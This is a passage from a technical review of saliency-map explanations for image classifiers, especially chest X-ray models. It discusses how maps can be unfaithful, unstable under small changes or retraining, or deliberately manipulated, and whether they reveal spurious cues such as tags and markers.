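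A mismatch between the map and the outlined area can mean that either the map or the model is at fault. The developer should discard the map if it misrepresents a sound model, but retrain the model if the map has correctly exposed a flaw. The mismatch alone does not show which is the case, a limit that Arun and colleagues recognise. For example, a chest tube in the film suggests pneumothorax, because doctors insert tubes to treat it, but much of the tube lies outside the outlined area. A map that correctly showed the model's reliance on the tube would therefore score lower.

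A match is just as ambiguous, and more dangerous, because nobody investigates it. Suppose that the model uses the lesion on 70 per cent of films, that the map is faithful on 60 per cent, and that the two are independent. When the model uses the token and the map is unfaithful, suppose the map highlights the lesion half the time. Then 48 per cent of films show a match, and the model used the token in one out of eight of those matches. These invented numbers show how a model can have a respectable overlap score despite a serious fault. If the model used the token on every film, all the matches would be false.

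To determine which row of the table a film belongs to, the tester has to rerun the model with parts of the film covered rather than produce more outlines. The tester covers first the lesion, then the token, and finally an irrelevant patch of the same size as a control. When the model could be using several cues at once, it helps to try the method first on a model that the tester has trained to use a known cue.

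## Checking that the map is stable

A deletion test checks a map only against the film it explains. It does not show whether a second exposure of the same patient, with the same pneumonia score of 0.93, would produce a map that marks the other lung. To find out, a tester changes something that should not matter and compares the maps from before and after the change.

### Measuring how far a map moves

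Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure stability with the local Lipschitz estimate. This is the largest change in the map, per unit of change in the image, among images close to the original:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|M(x) - M(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

Here $M(x)$ is the map for image $x$, and $\epsilon$ limits how far the search may go. Searching for the largest ratio requires computing many maps. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 per image for fast methods and 40 for LIME and SHAP, so their figures are lower bounds. They set no threshold for stability and use the estimate only to compare methods. These comparisons need care because the estimate depends on the scale of the map. For example, multiplying the model's score by 10 would make the gradient map's values and its Lipschitz estimate ten times larger,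 but the displayed map would look the same.

Two other measures, top-$k$ overlap and rank correlation, ignore scale. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked pixels that stay among the top $k$ after the change. Two unrelated maps of a 224-by-224 image would share about 2 per cent of their top 1,000 pixels. But if the brightest pixels are isolated from one another, shifting the map sideways by one pixel can reduce the overlap to zero without any visible difference. Rank correlation, which the randomisation tests also use, compares the order of all the pixels, so tens of thousands of dim background pixels can outweigh the bright patch that a radiologist would look at. It makes sense to report both measures and to calculate them again over coarser regions.

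### When a changed map is a fault

A change in the map counts as instability only if the model's output and the reasons for that output have stayed the same. The output is easy to check. In one of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's examples, a ResNet's predicted probability was 0.7308 for a photograph of a bull mastiff and 0.7307 for a nearly identical copy, yet the two gradient maps were very different.

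The reasons for a score are much harder to check. Suppose a classifier's score is the larger of two signals, $\max(a, b)$, where $a$ comes from the metal token and $b$ from the lung. On one exposure $a = 3.01$ and $b = 3.00$, and on the next $a = 3.00$ and $b = 3.01$. The score is 3.01 both times, but the gradient map marks only the token on the first exposure and only the lung on the second. The map is correct both times, because a different signal sets the score on each exposure.

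An assessor who covers the token gets a different impression. The score stays at 3.00 or above on both films because the lung signal is enough to keep it there. Covering only the lung also makes almost no difference, and the score drops only when both are covered. By this test, the model uses the same two interchangeable signals on both films, and the gradient map is unstable because it switches between them.

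Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) argue in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that the gradient map in such cases correctly gives the network's sensitivity to tiny changes in each image, so the fragility belongs to the network. For Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, whether an unstable map is acceptable depends on its purpose. A developer tracing a fault may want to see every influence on the output, including the unstable ones, while someone trying to understand the disease needs a map that shows only the features the model uses consistently.

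A practical check is to cover the same regions in both images and compare the drops in score. With a 7 by 7 grid, this takes 100 forward passes for a pair of images, including one for each uncovered image. If the drops agree but the maps do not, that is good evidence that the maps are unstable. The check misses the effects of combined regions, such as the token and the lung together, and cannot detect whether the model has switched from using a region's texture to using its shape.

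### Small changes to the image

One early experiment avoids the problem of verifying the reasons by fixing them in advance. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on handwritten digits coded from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for the same digits coded from −1 to 0. It has the same weights, and its first-layer biases cancel the shift $m$:

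$$b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m$$

Every unit in the second network therefore computes the same value as its counterpart in the first, and both networks classify 98.3 per cent of the digits correctly. Any difference between their maps comes from the explanation method.

The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input gave different ones. In a one-pixel example, the networks are $f_1(x) = 2x$ and $f_2(x) = 2(x + 1)$, and a black pixel has the value 0 in the first network's coding and −1 in the second's. Both networks output 0 for that pixel and have a gradient of 2, but multiplying the gradient by the pixel value gives 0 for the first and −2 for the second. With Integrated Gradients, the two maps differed when the baseline was all zeros and matched when it was set to the darkest value in the data. When Kindermans and colleagues shifted the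 images by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, the two Integrated Gradients maps differed whichever baseline they tried, and the checkerboard was visible in the attributions.

The tester can avoid part of this failure by adding the checkerboard to the baseline as well as to the image. The difference $x - x'$ and all the gradients along the path then stay the same, and so does the map. A baseline of zeros represents a different picture in the new coding than in the old one, so the two maps compare the image with different pictures. If a hospital's software update changes how films store brightness, it can therefore change the maps without changing any diagnosis, unless somebody converts the baseline too.

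Ghorbani and colleagues kept the network fixed and changed the image. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that the SqueezeNet network classified correctly and searched for changes of at most 8 intensity levels per pixel that altered the map but kept the label. They found such changes for the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, with little effect on the network's confidence. In a photograph of a trailer truck, for example, they moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to disturb.

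Under random noise of the same size, with each pixel moved 8 levels up or down, the maps from all three methods also kept less than 30 per cent of their top 1,000 pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues note, however, that this noise changed only local patches within the maps and did not substantially change their overall shape. The maps might therefore still support a claim about the general area, but not one about particular pixels.

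In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered photographs to produce maps they had chosen in advance. For each of six explanation methods, they took 100 ImageNet photographs and searched for a barely visible change to each that would make the VGG-16 network's map match the map of an unrelated photograph. A picture of a dog, for instance, ended up with the map of a cat. The classification never changed, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. They got comparable results with ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121.

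These changes took a few thousand optimisation steps to find, so they are weak evidence of how often maps fail on ordinary films. But they show that a map can change while the output stays steady, and that anyone who controls the images can control the maps. A developer can also alter a model so that its maps look harmless while its predictions stay almost the same.

Ordinary noise is the more common worry in a hospital. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. With a standard deviation between 0.5 and 2.5 per cent of the pixel range, accuracy fell only mildly, but the correlation between the maps before and after fell much faster. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola saw the same with noisy handwritten digits: the class probability barely moved,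 while some LIME and occlusion maps changed dramatically. (LIME also samples at random, so a tester should rerun it on the unchanged image to see how much of the variation has nothing to do with the noise.)

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) confirms the pattern for standard training. It compared gradient and Integrated Gradients maps before and after adding Gaussian noise that didn't change the prediction. On all three image datasets, the maps of conventionally trained networks were the least stable and degraded quickly as the noise increased.

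Results under distribution shift, where images come from a different source than the training data, are harder to interpret. In *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025) tested methods that explain a prediction by selecting a small set of image regions. Insertion and deletion scores fell by up to 40 per cent on the shifted images. On unfamiliar bird species, the selected regions broke into fragments and included irrelevant background. But these scores measure faithfulness, and a model may really be using the background when it classifies unfamiliar birds. The drop therefore does not establish that the maps were unstable, though it is a good reason to repeat the deletion test at every new hospital.

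### Why the map can move when the score does not

The gradient map is the slope of the score, and a slope can change quickly even where the height hardly changes. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient varies from one image to the next. For a small step $\delta$ in the image,

$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta, \qquad S(x + \delta) - S(x) \approx \nabla S(x)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

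If the step is at right angles to the gradient, $\nabla S(x)^\top \delta$ is zero. How much the score changes then depends on the square of the step's size, while how much the map changes depends on the size itself. For small steps, the square is far smaller.

The score $S(u, v) = u + 50v^2$ has a curvature of 100 in the direction of $v$. At the point (0, 0) the gradient is (1, 0), so all the map's weight is on $u$. After a step of 0.01 in $v$, the gradient is (1, 1) and both inputs have equal weight. The score rises by $50 \times 0.01^2 = 0.005$. The map changes by 1 over a distance of 0.01, so the local Lipschitz estimate is 100, the same as the curvature.

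Integrated Gradients is more stable here. With a baseline of (0, 0), it gives $v$ an attribution of 0 before the step and 0.005 after it. In a sum of one-input functions like this, each attribution can change only as much as that input's own part of the score. In a real network the inputs interact, so attribution can shift between them while the total stays fixed. This fits the finding by Ghorbani and colleagues that Integrated Gradients was harder to disturb but could still be disturbed.

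Dombrowski and colleagues prove that if the size of the Hessian never exceeds $H^*$ on a path of length $L$ between two images, the gradient map cannot change by more than $H^* L$. In the example above, the bound is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$, which equals the change that occurred. ReLU networks have no finite bound of this kind, because their gradient is constant within each linear piece and jumps at the edges, as it did for $\max(a, b)$.

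Maps are easier to change when the image has more pixels. A change of 0.01 in each of the 150,528 inputs of a 224-by-224 colour image is hard to see, but the combined step has a length of $0.01 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 3.9$. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 inputs, the length is about 0.55. Consistent with this, Ghorbani and colleagues found CIFAR-10 maps more robust than ImageNet maps, though the networks also differed. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they also found that the direction that changes the map most was largely at right angles to the direction that changes the score most, so a perturbation can change the map considerably with little effect on the score.

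### Retraining the model or changing the settings

Manufacturers retrain their models, and an assessor may want to know whether last year's maps still apply. Comparing maps across versions is a less clean test than changing the image, because a retrained network may be just as accurate but rely on different features. Arun and colleagues, whose chest X-ray study also tested how well maps locate disease, compared maps between separately trained networks, both with the same architecture and with different ones. For most of the eight saliency methods, the maps were less consistent than the results of networks trained to locate disease. An assessor therefore cannot carry a map over from one version to the next, although the study does not show how much of the inconsistency came from the maps and how much from the networks.

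*The Attribution Impossibility* describes larger repeated-training experiments on tabular data. In one, 20 small neural networks were trained from different random starts on a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements per patient. The SHAP rankings were unstable for 380 of the 435 pairs of measurements (87 per cent), meaning that the order of the pair flipped in more than 10 per cent of comparisons. For XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees one after another, the figure was 37 per cent. Part of the variation came from splitting the data into training and test sets differently each time. With a fixed test set, the XGBoost figure fell to 23 per cent.

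The same experiment separates the effect of retraining from the randomness of the explanation software. With one network held fixed, Kernel SHAP ran 20 times with different random samples of 50 background patients, and 11 per cent of pairs were unstable. With 200 background patients, this fell to 4 per cent. Most of the 87 per cent therefore came from retraining the networks. More computation can reduce sampling noise, but it does not remove differences caused by the choice of baseline. Kindermans and colleagues showed that changing the baseline alone produced visibly different Integrated Gradients maps for VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs.

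### What the Attribution Impossibility proves about pixels

Behind these experiments is a theorem from May 2026. Suppose that two features nearly always have the same value in the training data. The models $f = 0.9a + 0.1b$ and $g = 0.1a + 0.9b$ then make almost the same predictions and are equally accurate, but $f$ depends mostly on $a$ and $g$ mostly on $b$. *The Attribution Impossibility* calls the existence of such opposing models the Rashomon property, and proves that it rules out any ranking of features with three properties at once:

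- The ranking is faithful if it puts $a$ above $b$ whenever the model's attribution for $a$ is higher.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties.

A complete ranking must order $a$ and $b$. Suppose it puts $a$ above $b$ for $f$. Because the ranking is stable, it also puts $a$ above $b$ for $g$. But $g$ has a higher attribution for $b$, so the ranking is not faithful to $g$. If the ranking instead puts $b$ above $a$, the same argument shows that it is not faithful to $f$.

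"Faithful" here means only that the ranking agrees with the attribution scores, which may themselves misdescribe the model. "Complete" does not mean that the attributions add up to the change in output. The Lean proof assistant, which verifies every step of a proof, has checked the argument, and the central theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. Showing that a particular family of networks has that property requires separate evidence.

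Correlation alone is not enough for the order to flip. In the breast cancer data, the measurements "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped 48 per cent of the time across XGBoost models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, flipped only 2 per cent of the time.

The result needs care when applied to images, because the theorem ranks features by their importance across a whole dataset, while a saliency map explains one image at a time. A dataset-wide ranking makes sense for a column such as "worst area", but a pixel in row 40, column 60 may show rib on one film and lung on the next. On 64-pixel images of the digits 0 and 1, the XGBoost rankings were unstable for 572 of 2,016 pixel pairs. Those digits are centred and look much alike, so each pixel has a fairly constant meaning, which is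 seldom true of photographs.

The paper's general argument that opposing models must exist is also weaker for vision. The argument relies on swapping two input features of a model to get another model of the same kind with the same accuracy. This works for a fully connected network because the developer can swap the corresponding weights. A convolutional network applies the same small filter everywhere, so it generally cannot swap two pixels. Swapping neighbouring pixels would also damage fine edges in every image, so the data would no longer look the same.

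For image models, then, the Rashomon property must be demonstrated. This need not be difficult, because two equally accurate networks that rank two image regions in opposite order are enough. The theorem then applies to that pair of regions, whatever the architecture.

Whether the difference between the maps matters depends on the regions. If $a$ and $b$ are the left and right halves of the metal token, it doesn't matter which half ranks higher, and the attributions over the whole token add up to the same total for both models. But $b$ might be the grey border that the same hospital's scanner leaves on its films. When the hospital stops using tokens, the signal falls from 1.0 to 0.1 in $f$ but only to 0.9 in $g$. The two maps should then differ, because the models will fail in different circumstances. The theorem means that an assessor needs new maps after every retraining, but it gives no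 reason to distrust a map of one fixed model.

### Whether a steadier map is still faithful

A map can be stable without being faithful, so any method used to stabilize a map needs a check that the resulting map still describes the model in use.

#### Averaging over noise

SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Suppose that $S(u, v) = u + 0.01 \sin(100v)$. The curvature again reaches 100, and the slope in $v$ swings between 1 and −1 within a step of about 0.03. With noise of standard deviation 0.05, the positive and negative slopes cancel, and SmoothGrad gives $v$ almost no weight. Changing $v$ cannot move the score by more than 0.02, so this weight is a good answer for visible changes to the image but wrong for very small ones.

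SmoothGrad does not change the gradient of $u + 50v^2$. The slope with respect to $v$ is $100v$, which is linear, so averaging it over symmetric noise returns its value at the original input. SmoothGrad can average out rapid fluctuations in the gradient, but it cannot remove a steady change like this one.

In experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues, increasing the noise brought manipulated maps closer to the originals, and the smoothed maps were much harder to manipulate even when the attacker knew about the smoothing. But SmoothGrad keeps the faults of the method it smooths. Kindermans and colleagues found that it still failed their shift test when applied to gradient times input. It had also done poorly in the ROAR retraining test.

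#### Rounding off the kinks

The 2019 study by Dombrowski and colleagues also proposed replacing every ReLU with a smooth curve called softplus while computing the map:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

A smaller $\beta$ gives a gentler bend, and values around 1 worked well. For a one-layer network, this smoothing is provably equivalent to averaging over a particular kind of noise. The method needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

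In the token and lung example, $\max(a, b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$, so replacing the ReLU with softplus at $\beta = 1$ gives each signal a weight of about 0.50 on both exposures. The map no longer jumps, and equal weights fairly describe two interchangeable signals. But if $a = 5$ and $b = 3$, the token alone sets the score, yet the smoothed map still gives the lung a weight of 0.12. Smoothing could therefore make a model that relies on the token appear to use medical evidence slightly more than it does.

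The map describes the softplus network, but the hospital uses the ReLU network. A tester can compare the two networks' scores on the same films and run the deletion test on the ReLU network.

Training the network to be smooth from the start removes this mismatch. In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues used softplus during training, used weight decay to keep the weights small, and penalised large Hessians. Each step made gradient maps more stable on CIFAR-10, and the combination worked best. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) instead trains the network to widen the gaps between feature scores, without trying to reduce curvature. A tiny change can reverse the order of two regions that score 0.50 and 0.49, but is much less likely to do so if they score 0.60 and 0.40. In both cases the map is computed from the network in use, but that network may have learned to use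 different features from the one it replaces.

#### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

Adversarial training makes a network more robust by training it on images with the small changes that most increase its error. Bhusal and colleagues combined this with a smoothing block near the start of the network. The block blurs each feature map slightly, mixes the channels and adds the result to the original. They compared this combination with conventional training and with adversarial training alone, using Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

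Their mathematical argument covers a single-layer network, $f(x) = h(w^\top x)$, whose gradient map is $h'(w^\top x)\, w$. Changing the input makes this map brighter or dimmer but leaves the pattern of weights the same. The argument therefore cannot explain why the pattern itself changes in deep networks, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

The maps of the smoothed adversarial networks changed least under Gaussian noise. The table gives each network's accuracy and two further measures for gradient maps. Relative output stability is the relative change in the map divided by the change in the class scores, and lower is better. The ROAD score measures faithfulness, and higher is better.

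| Images | Training | Accuracy | Relative output stability | ROAD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Conventional | 89.9% | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Conventional | 90.9% | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette | Conventional | 96.3% | 2.74 | 0.13 |
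| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 2.77 | 0.19 |

The conventional networks have the best relative output stability on all three datasets, and the same is true for Integrated Gradients. Adversarial training worsens this measure, and smoothing reverses only some of this effect. The measure may be a little unfair to adversarial training, however. It divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores, and adversarial training makes those scores move less, so the ratio is larger even if the map changes no more than before.

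These results give little support to the objection that smoother maps are less faithful. ROAD scores for gradient maps rose with the full method, though in some cases only slightly. Scores for Integrated Gradients rose on two datasets and fell from 0.32 to 0.28 on Fashion MNIST. Each score measures how faithful a map is to its own network, using only images that all three networks classified correctly.

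The loss of accuracy is a far more serious problem. On ImageNette, the error rate rose from 3.7 to 33.4 per cent. No hospital should accept that increase to get a more stable explanation. Other architectures or weaker adversarial training might reduce accuracy less, but a developer would have to demonstrate this.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, without telling them which network had produced each map. The students rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that the map gave enough information to understand the decision. Their ratings averaged 2.08 for conventional training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. Their trust in the classification averaged 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14 respectively. When they compared the maps side by side, 58 per cent found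 the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand.

These ratings measure plausibility and trust, because the students made no decisions that could be right or wrong. The smoothed networks were about ten percentage points less accurate than the conventional ones on both collections, yet the students trusted them more, apparently because their maps were cleaner.

#### Averaging over models

*The Attribution Impossibility* recommends training many models and averaging their attributions, which gives up completeness by allowing ties between interchangeable features. On synthetic data, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate to below 1 per cent. Averaging helped less on the breast cancer data, where the order of the worst pair of features still flipped 29.8 per cent of the time with 25 models per average, against 44.8 per cent with single models. The rate reached zero with 50 models per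 average, but the experiment had only 50 models to draw from, so the averages were probably all identical.

Training 25 large vision models is expensive, and the averaged map describes the whole group rather than any single network. It can help a developer see which cues networks tend to learn from the training data. But if 12 of the 25 networks rely on the metal token and 13 on the lung, the averaged map will mark both, and the assessor still will not know which kind of network the manufacturer plans to sell.

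## Looking for spurious cues with saliency maps

Much of the case for saliency maps rests on a few well-known examples in which a map exposed a spurious cue. These are real successes, but the maps revealed something nobody had suspected in only one of them, and in all of them the proof came from other evidence.

### The husky, the horse and the COVID-19 detectors

To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The two wrong predictions were for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing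 any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After they saw LIME maps of the same photographs, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

This was a favourable test because snow is easy to see and name, the ten photographs included both telltale mistakes, and nearly half the students had thought of snow without a map. The same students answered before and after seeing the maps, and there was no comparison group that answered twice without them. But a second look alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 12 students to 25.

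The strongest case comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local image patterns statistically. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs, the two had almost the same average precision for horses, at 81.60 and 80.45 per cent. But for the neural network, maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlighted the horse and rider, while for the Fisher vector classifier they highlighted the lower left corner of the image. In about a fifth of the horse photographs, that corner contained a photographer's source tag that nobody had noticed.

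Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. When they removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". They had found the tag using the map, and the edits showed that the classifier relied on it. The tag was easier to find because it appeared in one in five horse photographs. Among ten chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one tag is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89 per cent.

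Before examining saliency maps, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) already had reason to suspect that COVID-19 detectors relied on spurious cues. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, they trained networks in the same way as several published detectors. The positive X-rays came from a collection of 408 images gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones from a collection of 112,120 taken at a single American hospital. The networks could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to predict the disease. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, they lost half of their predictive performance. Earlier research on pneumonia had also shown that networks can exploit the text on an X-ray.

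DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cause with saliency maps, using a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, the shoulders and the laterality markers, which are the letters that show the patient's left or right side. To test the markers, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative film and measured the change in log odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of COVID-19. The positive film's log odds fell by 5.63, and the negative film's rose by 13.85, which multiplies its odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's log odds as much, and only four raised the negative film's log odds more. Moving the shoulders of a negative film to the top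 corners, where they tend to appear in the positive collection, raised its log odds by 6.57.

These figures come from individual films, so they show how much a marker can change the network's output, but not how often this happens. A separate method pointed to the same cues. DeGrave and colleagues trained generative networks to turn negative films into convincing positive ones and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs, but they also frequently added or removed markers and altered the image borders.

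### Planting cues to see what the maps reveal

Published successes do not show how often saliency maps fail to reveal a spurious cue, because researchers cannot report a cue they did not notice. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, avoided this problem by planting cues themselves. They trained networks to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, to grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, and to distinguish ten breeds of dog. In some training sets, they gave the images of one class a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, they put a tag reading "MGH" on the hand X-rays in the pre-puberty class.

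To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they took clean images that it assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how many moved to the class $j$ that went with the cue in training:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\hat{y}(x_{\text{cue}}) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $\hat{y}(x)$ is the predicted class of the clean image and $\hat{y}(x_{\text{cue}})$ is the predicted class after adding the cue. If adding the tag changes the prediction to "pre-puberty" for 174 of 200 clean X-rays, the score is 0.87. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class. A model that scores 0.4 is in neither group, so the experiments do not cover partial reliance on a cue, which may be more common in practice.

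They compared maps by structural similarity, reading 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table below uses four comparisons:

- **Known cue:** the spurious model's map of a tagged image, against an ideal map that marks only the tag. High is good.
- **Unknown cue:** the spurious model's map of a clean image, against the normal model's map of the same image. High is bad, because nothing in the map would alert a developer who has no tagged images.
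- **False alarm:** the normal model's map of a tagged image, against the spurious model's map of it. High is bad.
- **False alarm, tag only:** the normal model's map of a tagged image, against the ideal map that marks only the tag. High is bad.

| Images | Method | Known cue | Unknown cue | False alarm | False alarm, tag only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
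| | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knee | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
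| | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The known-cue scores are mostly moderate or high, so a developer who already suspects a visible tag and looks at tagged images will probably see it marked. The stripes gave similar results. The blurred background did not: its known-cue scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. (The appendix also lists scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on blurred hand X-rays, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.)

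### When a map marks a tag that the model ignores

A saliency map that highlights the tag is useful evidence that the model relies on it only if maps for models that ignore the tag do not highlight it. In these experiments, they often did. On the dog photographs, the gradient map of a normal model was more similar to the tag-only map (0.76) than was the gradient map of a spurious model, which relies on the tag (0.71). Across all twelve rows, reliance on the tag raised the similarity by at most 0.21, and by less than 0.1 in eight of them.

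The scores may exaggerate the problem a little. A tag-only map is blank almost everywhere, so any map that is mostly dark will match much of it. A "normal" model may also respond slightly to the tag without changing its prediction, and rescaling the map can make that response look strong.

A later experiment, reported in *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), supports the main finding with a more direct measure. Clark and colleagues trained networks to distinguish 4,800 cats from 4,800 dogs. In one version of the training data, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each had it, and in a third, none did. The networks trained on the uneven version had clearly learned the cue, since their area under the ROC curve fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the label. Clark and colleagues then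 divided the average attribution inside the watermark area by the average over the whole image. A ratio of 1 means the area gets no special emphasis.

For all three kinds of network, the ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent. The watermark's presence accounted for 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Only 2 to 3 per cent depended on whether the watermark had predicted the label in training or had appeared equally often on cats and dogs. The watermark received the most emphasis in networks trained without any watermarked images.

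Much of this seems to come from brightness. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding so that white became 0, several methods emphasised the watermark less instead of more, including Integrated Gradients for the networks trained on watermarks. One would expect this of Integrated Gradients if the baseline stays at zero, which now stands for white.

The experiment tested two versions of LRP with the same settings as in the horse study. Its results weaken the inference from the horse maps, since LRP might have marked a bright tag in the corner whether or not the model relied on it. The discovery itself still stands, because the tests that cut out the tag and pasted it onto a car do not depend on any map.

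Clark and colleagues also took the absolute value of every attribution, which discards its sign. A watermark that consistently pushes the score towards "dog" should differ from a harmless one mainly in the sign of its attributions, so signed maps might separate the two better. The study covers one network design and does not include Grad-CAM, LIME or occlusion. Occlusion in particular should be less prone to marking a tag just because it is bright, since occlusion measures actual changes in the score.

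### What the evidence on unknown cues supports

The title of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues makes a claim about cues the developer does not know of, but the unknown-cue column supports that claim less than the title suggests. By their own reasoning, maps fail to warn a developer when the spurious models' maps of clean images are highly similar to the normal models' maps. For guided backpropagation, the similarity is high, at 0.64 to 0.75. For the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, the maps looked quite different, with a similarity between 0.32 and 0.42, which their own scale counts as weak or borderline.

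That does not mean the maps would have helped. Maps from two normal models trained from different random starts might differ just as much, and the published tables do not include that comparison. Noisy gradient maps get low similarity scores against almost anything. A developer has only one model, with no normal model to compare it with, and a clean film has no tag for the map to mark. These reasons make the conclusion plausible, but the similarity scores do not establish it.

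The user study is more direct evidence. Two hundred participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some received a warning about possible spurious cues. They saw the predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, TCAV (which scores how much a class depends on a concept the user defines with example images), or the training images that most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

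| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning, because no group clearly rejected the spurious model. With a warning, only the TCAV group did. This matters to an assessor because a rating of 3 would not stop a faulty model from going into use.

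The maps did make people somewhat more doubtful of the spurious model, though not doubtful enough. Without a warning, the median for that model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, a statistically significant difference, while the median for the normal model stayed at 4. Influential training images lowered the median to 3 for both models, which looks more like general caution.

Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field, so the result may underestimate how well an experienced developer would do. It also does not show what clinicians do when they see saliency maps from a biased model.

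### Information that people cannot see in the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that saliency maps can contain information about an unknown cue even if people cannot see it. They replaced the human reader with a second classifier, which predicts from an explanation whether the model behind it relies on a spurious cue.

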